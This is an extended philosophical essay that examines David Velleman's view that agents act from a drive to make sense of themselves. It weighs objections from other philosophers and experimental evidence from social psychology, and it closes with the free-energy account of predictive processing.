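Deciding to go home increases that option's lead over another drink from 0.5 to 1.3. The pull of another drink would now have to rise above 6.8 to change what she does, rather than 6.0 before she decided. This helps to explain why people don't reopen a decision whenever a temptation gets a little stronger.

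The table also illustrates epistemic freedom. Whether she expects to go home or to stay, her prediction would come true, although going home makes more sense to her before she decides.

On Velleman's account, the robot's need for a coherent story decides between the errands, and the strength of the subroutines only limits which announcements will come true. Simply adding up the motives leaves this out, and the omission matters when the drive is fairly weak. When *w* is 0.8, for example, staying has more support before the woman settles on anything, 5.82 to 5.72. But if she tells herself that she is leaving, the totals become 5.80 for going home and 5.58 for staying, so she goes. With these numbers, if she expects to go home, she will do so whenever *w* is above about 0.56.

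Velleman gives everyday examples of people using such predictions to get themselves to act. Someone puttering around the office at the end of the day announces that he is going home. Saying so gets him to leave, which he was not already about to do. Someone whose hand is hovering over a dish of candy says "No, I won't", because saying it may stop him from taking one. Experiments on people who predict their own behaviour bear on whether such statements have this effect.

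The intelligibility scores depend on the woman's self-conception. If she thought of herself as someone who always stays until closing time, staying might score 0.9, and she would have no conflict to resolve. Velleman takes a similar case from the psychologist Nuttin, in which a son considers lying to his parents to go on vacation with his friends. Whether he is willing to lie depends partly on how much he wants to go and partly on how far he can reconcile the lie with his self-image, which some people can do easily.

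### When the prediction fails

Velleman holds that declaring "I'm leaving" can tip the balance of a person's motives toward leaving. If the motives against leaving are too strong, the person stays despite having said this. Velleman calls such a declaration "ineffectual" and counts this as weakness of will.

Suppose that the woman's desire for another drink has a pull of 8.0 instead of 5.5, and *w* is still 2. She settles on going home. Going home now totals 7.0, but staying totals 8.2, so she stays. Her motives could not make her prediction true. She also lacked epistemic freedom, since only one of the two predictions could have been correct. Velleman notes that the opposite can also happen. If someone's motives will make him leave whatever he says, then "I'm leaving" is the only true thing for him to say. He may still be free to decide whether to go home, go out for a drink or take a walk.

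The woman presumably knows what she is doing when she orders the drink. If people don't act until they expect to, she must have changed her mind first, perhaps with a thought like "All right, one more." In that case, staying is fully her own action, even though it contradicts what she expected a minute earlier. Alternatively, her craving overcame the drive's restraint, as it may in Frankfurt's addict. Ordinary weakness of will looks more like a change of mind, which Velleman's theory can accommodate. But he then needs to explain why giving in is a failure, when she has only exchanged one expectation for another. He could answer that a craving she had underestimated led her to abandon the option that made more sense to her.

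Failed predictions do not account for every case of weakness of will. The woman might think she has better reason to go home but never expect to go, so no prediction of hers fails if she stays. In the numerical example, this could happen because her drive toward self-understanding has a weight of less than 1 and so never outweighs her stronger desire to stay.

Repeated failures can also change what makes sense to her. Suppose that after many late nights she comes to think of herself as someone who always stays. The intelligibility of going home falls to 0.5, and that of staying rises to 0.8. Her desire for another drink is back to its original 5.5, and *w* is 2. Even if she now settles on going home, that option totals only 6.2, against 6.5 for staying. She could have kept the same resolution before she formed this view of herself, but the drive that would then have helped her to leave now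 gives more support to the habit.

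## What counts as a reason for acting on this view?

The woman deciding whether to stay for another drink is tired and has an early start. Velleman thinks these facts are reasons for her to go home because either would help her explain going. In general, he holds that a reason for an action is a consideration the agent could use to explain doing it.

The explanation has to mention something that already moves her. When you catch a glass on purpose, you could spell out your reasoning like this:

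1. I want to save that glass.
2. I can save it by putting out my hand.
3. So I'll put out my hand.

On Davidson's account, the first line of your practical reasoning expresses your desire, and being influenced by a reason is the same thing as being moved by the desire and the belief. Velleman disagrees, because a desire and a belief can also move your hand in a reflex, when you aren't reasoning at all. He holds that the desire moves you, while the fact that you have the desire is a reason because it would explain the movement.

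### Two senses of "making sense"

Velleman often says more briefly that reasons are considerations in light of which an action would make sense. He takes "make sense" from theoretical inquiry, where something makes sense to people when they can explain it. He does so because, if the phrase meant "has the support of reasons", every theory of reasons could accept the definition, and it would not help anyone pick out a reason.

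Many things explain what people do without justifying it. Parkinson's disease, for example, may be the reason *why* a man trembles without being a reason *for* him to tremble. Velleman accepts this distinction and uses it to define the reason for which someone acts. It is a fact that the agent treats as a justification, rightly or wrongly, and his treating it that way helps explain what he does.

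The man can explain his trembling by his disease, so the definition seems to make the disease a reason to tremble. Velleman's best answer is that a reason must be able to influence a rational agent, and thinking about Parkinson's would not start or stop the tremor. Reasons apply only to behaviour that an agent's understanding can help to guide.

### Unneeded shoes and a torturer

Jonathan Dancy asked how the view could allow for reasons *against* doing something. Velleman replied in 2004 that these are considerations that make an action harder to understand. Suppose Dancy is shopping for shoes and remembers that he doesn't need any. "Buying shoes I don't need" accurately describes what he is doing but doesn't explain why, so it wouldn't answer his question if he stopped and wondered "What am I doing?" Adding that he can't resist a bargain would answer it, and he would then have a reason for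 buying the shoes as well as one against.

Dancy also imagined a torturer whose victim's screams make him certain that he is causing terrible pain. If reasons are considerations that let an agent know what he is doing, the screams seem to be reasons for him to continue. Velleman answered that the relevant knowledge has to explain the action. The torturer learns from the screams what effect he is having, but not why he is producing it.

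This answers the example as Dancy gave it. But if the torturer enjoys cruelty and knows that he does, the screams and his enjoyment together explain very well why he goes on, so the definition makes the screams a reason for him to continue. Velleman cannot easily deny this, since he allows that a cruel act can be intelligible. He can reply that having a reason to do something falls far short of being morally justified in doing it, and that anyone who bases reasons on what people want has to say the same about this torturer. A critic who thinks the pleasure counts for nothing will reject both theories.

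Dancy's most probing objection was that an agent can explain his action only by citing what he thought favoured it. Explanations of action would then depend on reasons, so Velleman could not define reasons in terms of explanation without circularity. Velleman replied that motives affect people before they reason. Hunger already draws a person toward food, so it can explain her eating without first counting as a reason. A reason's own influence could not by itself make an action intelligible.

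The reply works well for hunger, but less well for a woman who remembers that she owes a colleague ten dollars and pays it back. The thought that she owes the money seems to move her, and she already regards that as a reason. Velleman has to find a motive she had before she saw the debt as a reason, such as a wish to be honest. Perhaps there always is one, but in cases like this the theory seems to give us more reason to assume it than the example does.

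### Reasons that are not about means and ends

Velleman thinks philosophers have settled for a means-end picture of reasons because they rarely look at the reasons people give. A man asked why he is whistling says he's happy. Someone who turns down a glass of wine says "I don't drink." People worry about someone's problems because they are his friend, shake their heads because they think someone is wrong, and hang up a woman's picture because they admire her. A guest whose host is surprised to find him already there says "I'm punctual."

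Velleman concedes that one can make a means-end argument for most courses of action, but he denies that any such argument would capture the force of these answers. The whistler isn't whistling to become happy, or to let anyone know that he is.

A defender of desire-based reasons can easily explain some of these cases. The punctual guest presumably wants to be on time and leaves home early for that purpose. People usually shake their heads to tell someone they disagree, though they also do it alone over a newspaper. The friend wants things to go well for the person he worries about, but worrying is a poor way to bring that about, and he would probably be puzzled by the suggestion that he worries in order to help.

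Whistling is the hardest case. The man's happiness may not be a reason *for* whistling at all, but only the reason *why* he whistles, as surprise is the reason why you smile when a friend walks into your office. This is a better response than saying that he whistles to satisfy a desire to whistle. "Because I want to" is a less informative answer than "Because I'm happy", and it leaves out the happiness. Velleman can say that the man notices his good mood and goes on whistling because it fits, like the person who settles down to have a good cry, but this is true of only some whistlers.

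The list therefore gives means-end accounts some trouble, but that alone does not favour Velleman. In *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, Darwall (2003) reports that Dancy not only denies that all reasons depend on desires, but also holds that the fact that one desires something is never itself a reason to act. A philosopher with this view could say that the friend's trouble is the reason to worry about him, regardless of what anybody wants or what would explain the worrying.

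Velleman's view has the advantage of identifying what all these answers have in common, which is that each explains an action. Happiness explains whistling, admiration explains the picture on the wall, and wanting a result explains taking steps to get it. Means-end reasons are then one kind of explanatory reason among others. Velleman even treats the axioms of decision theory as conditions that make an agent's preferences intelligible.

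The same generality causes a problem with the guest. Suppose he arrives an hour late and says "I'm never on time." This explains his lateness just as well as "I'm punctual" explained his being early, but his host will hear it as a poor excuse. Velleman would have to count the habit as some reason for being late. He could add that the guest probably likes his host and dislikes giving offence, so coming on time would have made more sense overall. But a guest who didn't care about his host or about giving offence would have no such reason to come on time.

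### Between internal and external reasons

Williams called a reason *internal* if it counts as a reason for someone only because of his inclinations, and *external* if it counts regardless of them. He believed that all reasons are internal. Korsgaard objected that a consideration that doesn't move someone may be no reason for him, but that Williams had overlooked another possibility, that the person is failing to respond rationally to a reason he has. Velleman thinks this objection is sound, but that Korsgaard's side must still show which considerations ought to move everybody, which is hard.

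Velleman tries to avoid choosing between internal and external reasons by returning to belief. A man might have no inclination to accept what seems true about tomorrow's weather. Do dark clouds give him no reason to believe that it will rain, or is he irrational to ignore them? On Velleman's account, he has no beliefs about the weather at all, and evidence is a reason only for someone who is trying to believe what is true. Reasons for belief are like internal reasons in that they depend on an inclination, but like external reasons in that anyone who can form beliefs on a subject has that inclination. Two people with the same evidence about the weather therefore have the same reasons for belief, however different their temperaments.

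Velleman holds that a single motive, the drive toward self-understanding, lies behind every reason for acting. In a commentary on *How We Get Along*, Clark asks why this should be so (Clark, Schapiro and colleagues, *Special Issue VII*, 2014). He closes the door against a draught because he wants to be warm, and puts on his glasses because he wants to read the fine print. These seem to be two motives with nothing further in common. Clark reports Velleman's answer that self-understanding is like efficiency. Nobody can pursue efficiency alone, but people can pursue warmth or reading efficiently and still want the warmth for its own sake. Similarly, Clark can want to be warm for its own sake while seeking warmth only in ways that make sense to him.

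The parallel with belief is imperfect, though, because what would explain an action depends heavily on who is acting, whereas evidence of rain doesn't depend on who is looking at it. A draught helps to explain why a man who feels cold would shut the door, but not why someone who enjoys fresh air would. Clark argues more generally that even if all agents want to understand themselves, what gives them that understanding may always depend on desires they just happen to have. There would then be no particular reason that everyone shares.

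Velleman can claim that everyone shares the *test* for reasons, but this is less than most externalists want. It also brings him closer to Williams than he implies when he calls his view a middle position. Nadeem Hussain raised a separate doubt by asking whether an agent could accept that an action makes sense and still wonder if he ought to do it.

### Causes and stories

In *Self to Self*, Velleman says that reasons make an action understandable "in the causal terms of folk psychology", the everyday vocabulary of desires, moods, beliefs and traits. If someone is interested in jazz, that interest would explain why she goes to nightclubs. It can therefore both motivate her to go and be her reason for going.

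The same book describes people as narrators of their own lives who act to continue the story coherently, much like the robot with two errands. Velleman had assumed that a narrative was just a way of formulating a causal explanation. If so, it would not matter whether an agent sought a narrative or a causal explanation. In a note to the book's introduction, which first appeared in 2006, he says he has come to doubt that assumption. He now thinks that a narrative also conveys a distinct, non-causal kind of understanding, and that this complicates his view of practical reason in ways he has yet to explore.

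Narrative and causal understanding could support different actions. Suppose the jazz lover lost interest years ago, and the club where she heard her first concert is about to close. Going on the last night would round off the story nicely, though her present tastes wouldn't explain it. If narrative understanding can supply reasons by itself, she has a reason to go. If only causal understanding can, she has a reason only if some trait of hers would explain her going, such as a sentimental streak or a liking for neat endings. Many people do like neat endings, so the two kinds of understanding may seldom support different actions in practice.

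The definition of a reason relies on causal understanding. Whether the buyer's lack of need for the shoes counts against buying them depends on what moves him, not on whether the purchase would fit well into his life story. Velleman's account of the self also relies on causal understanding. He argues that when a person looks for the causes of her behaviour, one cause she may find is the understanding she is using to look, and so she credits the behaviour to herself. A feeling for how a story should go need not involve any search for causes, so Velleman would need another argument to show that behaviour guided by that feeling is equally her own.

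### A joke that was funny only at the time

Velleman (2014), in *Symposium on How We Get Along Responses to Critics*, extends the account from actions to values. What is valuable is what it makes sense to value. The admirable is what it makes sense to admire, and the funny is what it makes sense to laugh at. A joke is funny because it makes sense to laugh at it, and laughing makes sense because the joke resembles other things that make one laugh, upsets one's expectations and isn't too disgusting.

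People also laugh at things without finding them funny, as a drunk may laugh at a joke he knows is feeble. For Velleman, finding a joke funny means laughing in a way that is sensitive to whether laughing makes sense. This is more than a reaction, just as a good cry is more than sobbing, but it doesn't require judging that the joke is funny.

In another of Clark and colleagues' commentaries, Justin D'Arms describes a man on a date with a woman he finds beautiful and interesting. She tells a story, and he laughs sincerely and in the right places. When he repeats it to a friend the next day, he realises that it isn't funny. Her delivery wasn't especially funny either. He laughed because he was attracted to her and enjoying the evening. His laughter therefore made perfect sense, even though the story wasn't funny by his own standards.

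D'Arms considers three replies on Velleman's behalf:

- Laughing was not really the most intelligible response. D'Arms worries that Velleman would then be deciding what is intelligible by asking what is funny, when he had promised to do the opposite.
- The story was funny that night, though it is not a funny story. Velleman allows such conflicts elsewhere, as when a woman thinks she had a child too young but doesn't wish that she hadn't had the child. D'Arms objects that people call things funny partly in order to separate the joke from the mood they were in.
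- Only some of the considerations that make laughter intelligible bear on whether a joke is funny. D'Arms prefers this reply, but it requires Velleman to say which ones do.

Velleman takes the third. People learn that drink makes them quicker to laugh, cry or lose their tempers, and that anxiety heightens many of their responses. They can discount such general influences and ask whether laughing would make sense *other things being equal*. Without the attraction, laughing at the woman's story would make no sense, so the story wasn't funny.

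Discounting general influences is not enough to handle nervous laughter. Some people laugh at funerals from nerves, without becoming any quicker to admire or to get angry. If the nerves affect only their laughter, they are not a general influence to be discounted, and the eulogy might still count as funny. Velleman also distinguishes the target of a response from its circumstances, which helps here. Indigestion may be partly responsible for a driver's anger, but the target of his anger is the other driver. Likewise, the nervous mourner may not be laughing *at* the eulogy.

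Velleman and D'Arms still disagree about disgusting jokes. When someone tells a clean joke over a disgusting meal, Velleman discounts the disgust caused by the meal, but he doesn't discount disgust at a joke, because it belongs to the joke and makes laughing at it less intelligible. He concludes that a disgusting joke isn't funny, though it might have been if it were less disgusting. D'Arms thinks a joke can be both funny and offensive, and that its offensiveness may make it more sensible not to laugh. D'Arms's description is closer to ordinary experience, since people often admit a joke is funny while wishing nobody had told it.

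## Is there evidence that people want to make sense of themselves?

Velleman's theory depends on the psychological claim that people are motivated to act in ways they can explain and foresee. He was confident of this in his 2014 replies, where he wrote that social psychologists had shown for over fifty years how strongly people are motivated to live up to their conceptions of themselves. He called this "perhaps the most robust finding of social psychology".

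Velleman had been more cautious in a 2000 paper, reprinted in *Self to Self*, which goes through the experiments in detail. He tentatively concluded that people tend to act in line with the motives and traits they think they have, and added that the research is consistent with the idea that they do so because they want to find themselves explicable and predictable. But people might also act in character because they want to look good, avoid guilt or seem consistent to others, and the experiments support his theory only if they rule out these motives.

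Velleman took the idea from Prescott Lecky, an American psychologist whose book *Self-Consistency* was published posthumously in 1945. Lecky described a bright pupil who cannot learn to spell, however much tutoring he gets. At some point the boy accepted that he was a poor speller, and now he misspells words, just as he refuses to steal, because doing otherwise would be out of character. Velleman thinks Lecky exaggerated but hopes he was partly right, and admits that his reasons for hoping so are philosophical, not evidence.

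### Saying what one does not believe

The best-known evidence comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people are supposed to feel when their attitudes and behaviour conflict. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave people an extremely tedious task and then asked them to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. They offered some $1 and others $20. Those offered $1 came to believe the task had been enjoyable, while those offered $20 went on thinking it tedious.

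On Velleman's reading, the people offered $1 could not explain why they had lied. They did it because an experimenter with authority asked them to, but people are bad at noticing that kind of pressure, and $1 seemed too little to explain the lie, whereas $20 seemed enough. If they had enjoyed the task, however, there was no lie to explain, so they came to believe that they had. This belief could help only if they didn't notice that they had changed their minds, since an opinion formed afterwards could not explain what they had said earlier.

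Daryl Bem proposed that no motive is involved. He argued that people often infer their own attitudes as an observer would, and an observer would presume that someone who praises a task for only a dollar liked it. Velleman replies that an observer works out a person's attitude only if he wants to know it, so Bem's explanation also assumes a wish for self-knowledge. This reply is fair when working out the attitude takes some effort, but people also draw many conclusions about themselves without wanting to.

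A bigger problem for Velleman is that people may have decided the task was fun to avoid feeling foolish about telling a pointless lie for a dollar. Velleman accepts that this motive may well have contributed, and that dissonance theory would lose most of its support if the motive explained all the results.

Later experimenters usually varied choice instead of payment. They had students write in favour of something they opposed, such as higher tuition fees, and reminded only some of them that they were free to refuse. The theory predicts that the reminded students will move further toward the position they defended, because they can't explain their essay by saying they had to write it. In a 1983 experiment of this kind, with only ten students in each condition, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect, a difference of 2.4 standard deviations between the averages (*d* = 2.40).

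Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated a modified version in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and kept 3,822 for the main analysis. A third group wrote about other topics that a university committee might look into. The averages were as follows:

| | Essay for the policy, reminded of choice | Essay for the policy, told to write | Neutral essay, reminded of choice |
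|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions (*d* = −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04). Students who wrote in favour of the policy did support it slightly more than those who wrote the neutral essay (*d* = 0.26). They also felt more conflicted and uncomfortable, as dissonance theory predicts. But among the students who had been reminded of their choice, those who felt worse about writing for the policy supported it *less* afterwards. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out that students persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments for higher fees.

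Critics of the replication objected that the students who were simply told to write still felt moderately free, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that nine earlier studies had reported higher ratings of freedom in the same condition and were still counted as support for the theory. Another group of critics found that students who felt freer while writing for the policy changed their opinions more. Sleegers and his co-authors pointed out that this is only a correlation, and that students with strong opinions may both feel less free and be harder to persuade.

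Sleegers and colleagues also collected 104 earlier experiments of this type. These averaged fewer than 17 people per condition, and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance for any of them. Detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology would take about 86 people per condition. They do not claim to have refuted dissonance theory, since they tested only one of the methods used to study it. Even so, it is hard to defend calling a literature like this "most robust".

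The failure to find an effect of choice is a particular problem for Velleman. If people change their opinions in order to explain what they did, then students who can say "I was told to" should have less need to change theirs. He could reply that every student had a good explanation, because the instructions said the committee already had enough arguments against the policy and now wanted some in favour. This reply is plausible, but Vaidis and his colleagues based those instructions on the 1983 experiment and others like it, so it would also make the earlier results much weaker evidence for a wish to understand oneself.

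Velleman's version of the theory is also difficult to test. In 1972, Mark Snyder and Ebbe Ebbesen reminded some people of their original opinion, expecting this to increase dissonance and so produce more change of opinion. Their results went against this prediction. Velleman answers that the reminder also makes it harder for people to change their minds without noticing, and that what they do will depend on which view of the whole situation is most coherent. If so, the theory could have accommodated either result, and the experiment gives it little support.

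### Being told what one is like

Research on labelling is closer to Lecky's speller, because it concerns what people do rather than what they think afterwards. In 1975, Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen repeatedly told one group of schoolchildren that they *were* tidy and another that they *ought to be*. Both groups littered less than before, and less than a group that heard neither message. But the children told they were tidy improved more, and their improvement lasted, whereas those told they ought to be tidy went back to littering as much as the comparison group. The researchers found a similar difference in arithmetic when they told children that they were skilful and motivated.

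The experiment may show only that children respond better to compliments ("you are tidy") than to what sound like complaints ("you ought to be tidy"). Joan Grusec and Erica Redler tried to rule out this explanation in 1980. They got children who had won marbles in a game to give some of the marbles to poor children. Then they praised some of the winners for giving, told others that they were the kind of people who like to help, and said nothing to the rest. The winners went on playing alone while an experimenter watched through a one-way mirror, and later they had a chance to give away some coloured pencils.

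Among eight-year-olds, praise and the label increased gifts of marbles equally, but only the label increased gifts of pencils. Neither had any effect on five- and six-year-olds, and both worked equally well with ten-year-olds. Grusec and Redler suggested that the youngest children didn't yet understand lasting traits, while the oldest could conclude from praise alone that they were helpful. Nancy Eisenberg and her colleagues later found that getting children to donate once made them more generous afterwards only if they were old enough to understand that traits are stable. The effect was stronger in children who scored higher on a separate measure of desire for consistency.

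These results fit the idea that people act on a conception of themselves. In the marble experiment, the children thought they were alone, which counts against the rival explanation that they only wanted to impress the experimenter. But a child who has heard that she is helpful may give away her pencils because she likes being a helpful person and wants to keep deserving the description. Velleman concedes that a wish to think well of oneself could in principle explain all these experiments. To rule out that explanation, researchers need evidence of people acting in line with an *unflattering* view of themselves.

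### Unflattering views of oneself

In 1962, Aronson and Carlsmith asked people to pick out the schizophrenics from a set of photographs. The photographs had been cut at random from a Harvard yearbook, so there were no right answers and the experimenters could report whatever scores they liked. Some people were told that they had failed repeatedly and then suddenly begun to succeed. When they could redo the last set, they changed more of their answers than people who were told they had failed throughout, as if they preferred consistent failure to unexpected success.

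This result would be very good evidence for Lecky if it were reliable, but other researchers have repeated it only some of the time. The most convincing repetition, by Jeanne Marecek and David Mettee in 1972, involved people who already had a low opinion of themselves and were fairly certain of it. William Swann has suggested that most of the other attempts failed because people don't hold firmly to a view of their abilities that they formed in a laboratory a few minutes earlier. His explanation is reasonable, but it limits the effect to views that people are sure of.

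Swann's own research on what he calls self-verification provides better evidence that people want confirmation even of their faults. He found that people with a poor opinion of themselves tend to choose partners who share it and to feel more committed to them. If someone seems to think too highly of them, they behave in ways that correct the impression. They are also more likely to believe and remember comments that agree with their view of themselves.

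Vanity cannot explain why someone would prefer a partner with a low opinion of him. But he might fear that a partner who admires him will be disappointed, or expect to get on more easily with someone who has no illusions about him. He would then be seeking security in his dealings with other people. Velleman also notes that Swann studied how people select and interpret what others think of them. The work shows that a bad speller chooses friends who know he can't spell, but not that he misspells words to stay in character.

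### Acting on a mistaken feeling

Velleman thinks that emotions make a better test than traits, because people have less reason to flatter themselves about being angry. In 1962, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer gave people injections of adrenaline and told them it was a vitamin. They warned only some of the participants that the injection would make their hearts race and their hands tremble. Each participant then spent time with an actor who became either angry or playful. Those who received adrenaline without a warning were the most likely to act the same way, apparently because they took their racing hearts for anger or high spirits. Other researchers have repeatedly criticised the experiment's methods.

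Dolf Zillmann and his colleagues used exercise instead. In their 1974 experiment, someone provoked the participants, who then exercised hard and later got a chance to retaliate. Those who had to wait for the chance retaliated more than those who got it soon after exercising. People's bodies stay aroused for some time after they stop feeling the effects of exercise. In a further experiment, people reported stronger sexual arousal from erotic material during this interval than before or after it. This suggests that the people who waited to retaliate had probably attributed their remaining arousal to anger.

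This is some of the best evidence in Velleman's review that what people think they feel affects what they do. Vanity is an unlikely explanation, and bodily arousal alone would have made people retaliate most just after exercising. But they may not have been trying to make sense of themselves. Someone who thinks he is furious may infer that he has been badly treated, and retaliate because he thinks the other person deserves a harsh response. To support Velleman, an experiment would have to show that people retaliate partly because that is what an angry person would intelligibly do.

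### Predicting what one will do

Velleman's mechanism also implies that expecting to do something can help to bring it about. In 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman published experiments that bear directly on this, though Velleman mentions them only in a footnote about how badly people predict their own compliance. Sherman had callers ask people whether they would spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity if someone asked them to. Nearly half said they would. When another caller later made the request, about 31% agreed, compared with about 4% of people who had not made a prediction. Far more people predicted they would agree than would have done so without the first call, but making the predictions brought people's behaviour much closer to them.

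Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues reported a similar effect on voting in 1987. Just before the 1984 US presidential election, they asked a few dozen students whether they expected to vote. About 87% of those who answered voted, compared with about 62% of students who were not asked. Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated the experiment with a far larger sample of voters and reported in 2003 that the question did not increase turnout. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, still find a small average effect across different kinds of behaviour. In 2016, Chantelle Wood and colleagues estimated it at about 0.24 standard deviations, and Sarah Wilding and colleagues at about 0.14.

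The pooled results therefore give some support to the idea that predicting an action makes it more likely. But most of these questions concern things that people think they ought to do. Someone who tells a caller that she would help a charity has reminded herself of her values, and may feel guilty or feel that she has broken her word if she then refuses. To test Velleman's account more fairly, researchers could ask people to predict something that nobody approves or disapproves of, such as which of two similar routes they will take to work, and keep the answers private.

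The small size of the effect is not a serious problem for Velleman, since even a weak drive can decide between nearly balanced motives. A failed replication doesn't count heavily against him either, because on his view people who aren't asked for a prediction also form an expectation before they act. But the experiments test what happens when people make a prediction early and say it aloud, so they provide no evidence for his much stronger claim that people hold back from acting until they expect to act.

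Velleman explains why this is hard to observe. He thinks the processes that keep people consistent with themselves are largely unconscious, with practical reasoning as their "conscious tip". They normally go unnoticed because a person's character, self-conception and behaviour agree. Experimenters have to create a mismatch by making people believe something false about themselves. This is a legitimate way to study a mechanism, but it doesn't show how often the mechanism affects ordinary actions, and Velleman's theory requires it to affect all of them.

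### Curiosity turned on oneself

Velleman suggests that the drive for self-understanding is a by-product of two more general traits, curiosity about what goes on in one's surroundings and awareness of oneself as part of those surroundings. A creature with both will want to understand its own behaviour along with everything else, and directive knowledge gives it a way to do so. He therefore does not think that evolution had to provide a special drive for self-understanding, and on his account the human will was not designed for anything.

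Velleman offers this partly as an alternative to Bratman's view that intentions exist because planning ahead is useful. Planning gives people time to think and lets them coordinate what they do. But someone who will only mark a ballot seems to gain nothing practical by deciding how to vote before she reaches the booth. Velleman thinks she may still decide early, because it is uncomfortable not to know what one will do about something important.

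This story assumes little, since nobody doubts that people are curious and self-aware. But curiosity often leads people toward what they don't yet understand. Someone curious about herself might take up parachuting just to find out how she would react. Velleman can say that her curiosity makes this an intelligible thing for her to do, but wanting to discover something new about herself is still different from wanting to do what she can already explain.

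The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie gives a different account in *Conscious Intentions*, meant to complement the others. She argues that conscious intentions are valuable largely because they help people cooperate. People who work together have to be predictable to each other, whereas in a fight you try to predict your opponent while staying unpredictable yourself. Collaborators may be unsure whether they want the same thing, who should do what and when, or how much they both know.

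People can do some of this coordination without conscious intentions. They automatically fall into step with each other and follow each other's gaze. But these processes fail when people can't see the same things, when there are too many people to keep track of, or when the task is new, and then they have to talk. Pacherie cites an experiment in which the psychologist Herbert Clark and his co-workers gave pairs of people the parts of a television stand to put together. One pair, Ann and Burton, worked out what to do as they went along. Ann would propose something, such as where a crossbar should go, and Burton would agree or suggest a change.

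To coordinate by announcing their intentions, people had to be aware of them. Their intentions also had to be a reliable guide to what they would do, or announcing them would have been pointless. Pacherie therefore agrees with Velleman that intentions provide self-knowledge, but she thinks this role is subordinate to coordination. People's conscious control of what they do alone may be a by-product of an ability that became established because it helped them act together.

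Her account fits some of the evidence at least as well as his. Swann's subjects wanted other people to see them accurately, which makes joint activity easier, and Sherman's subjects had told a caller what they would do. It is less obvious that the children who gave away marbles when they thought they were alone were coordinating with anyone, though a habit learned around other people could persist in private.

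Velleman could accept much of this, because a drive can make people want something other than what it evolved for. Sexual desire exists because it leads to offspring, but it is not usually a desire for offspring. Similarly, evolution might have given people a wish to understand themselves because those who had it were easier to work with. But he cannot accept that people want only to be intelligible to *others*. A boxer who feints tries to mislead his opponent about what he will do next, but he still needs to know it himself.

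## Is the brain's effort to predict itself the same drive?

Social psychologists have not settled whether people have a general drive to make sense of themselves. Neuroscience might help, because some neuroscientists describe the whole brain in terms that sound like Velleman's. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will get from the senses and works to reduce prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual signals.

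The brain can reduce prediction error by changing its beliefs or by changing the world. In *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of the same name by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston, Lundh (2026) gives an example of each. You change your mind when something that looked like an apple turns out to be a frog, and you open a window when a room is too warm. Theorists call this combination of perception and action active inference. Velleman similarly thinks that you can make a belief about your own behaviour true by adjusting either the belief or the behaviour.

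In *The self-evidencing brain*, the philosopher Hohwy treats reducing prediction error as the only principle of the brain's activity. If that is right, a drive toward self-understanding would have to be a special case of reducing prediction error, and evidence about the brain might support Velleman's psychology. But "prediction" here is a technical term for a pattern of neural activity that assigns probabilities to possible signals, and the person usually knows nothing about it.

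### Surprisal and free energy

The surprisal of an observation *o* is −ln *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability that the brain's model gives to *o*. An observation expected with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of about 0.1, and one expected with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of about 4.6. Surprisal measures only improbability, so a welcome observation can have as high a surprisal as an unwelcome one. For example, people have to stay at around 37°C to exist, so *Prefrontal Computation as Active Inference* treats a body temperature of 37°C as much better evidence of someone's continued existence than one of −5°C.

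The brain cannot easily work out *p*(*o*), because it would have to consider every hidden state of the world that might have produced *o*. Friston, a British neuroscientist, proposed that it reduces a different quantity, called free energy:

*F* = KL[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s*|*o*)] − ln *p*(*o*)

Here *s* stands for the hidden causes of the observation, and *q*(*s*) is the brain's current estimate of them. *p*(*s*|*o*) is the estimate the brain would reach if it drew the right conclusion from its model and the observation. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current estimate is from the right one, and is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The second term is the surprisal. Free energy is therefore never less than surprisal, as *Brain activity and cognition* explains, and reducing free energy lowers the upper limit on surprisal.

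The brain can calculate this formula even though it contains a probability that the brain cannot work out. Multiplying *p*(*s*|*o*) by *p*(*o*) gives *p*(*o*, *s*), the probability that the model gives to the observation and its causes together. The two terms therefore combine into the average of ln *q*(*s*) − ln *p*(*o*, *s*), weighted by the brain's own estimate, and the brain already has both *q*(*s*) and *p*(*o*, *s*).

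Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sleeper's brain gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1. She wakes cold. Given the cold, her brain's model implies an 80% chance that the window is open and a 20% chance that the blanket has slipped, but at first her brain treats the two as equally likely.

| | Divergence | Surprisal | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wakes up cold | 0.22 | 2.30 | 2.53 |
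| Her brain settles on the right estimate of the cause | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| She shuts the window and is warm again | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Perception can only remove the divergence. As long as her model stays the same, she has to act to reduce the surprisal.

### How a predicted movement causes itself

Hohwy describes bodily movement without separate commands to the muscles. When you reach for a cup, the sequence is roughly this:

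1. Your brain predicts the sensations of your hand grasping the cup.
2. Your hand is still on the table, so your muscles and joints send different signals, and there is a prediction error.
3. Your brain assigns the prediction high *precision*, which means that it treats the prediction as more reliable than the incoming signals and does not revise it.
4. The prediction reaches your reflexes, which move your arm until the signals match.

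*The Problem of Mental Action* mentions an apt description of such predictions, "self-fulfilling motor fantasies".

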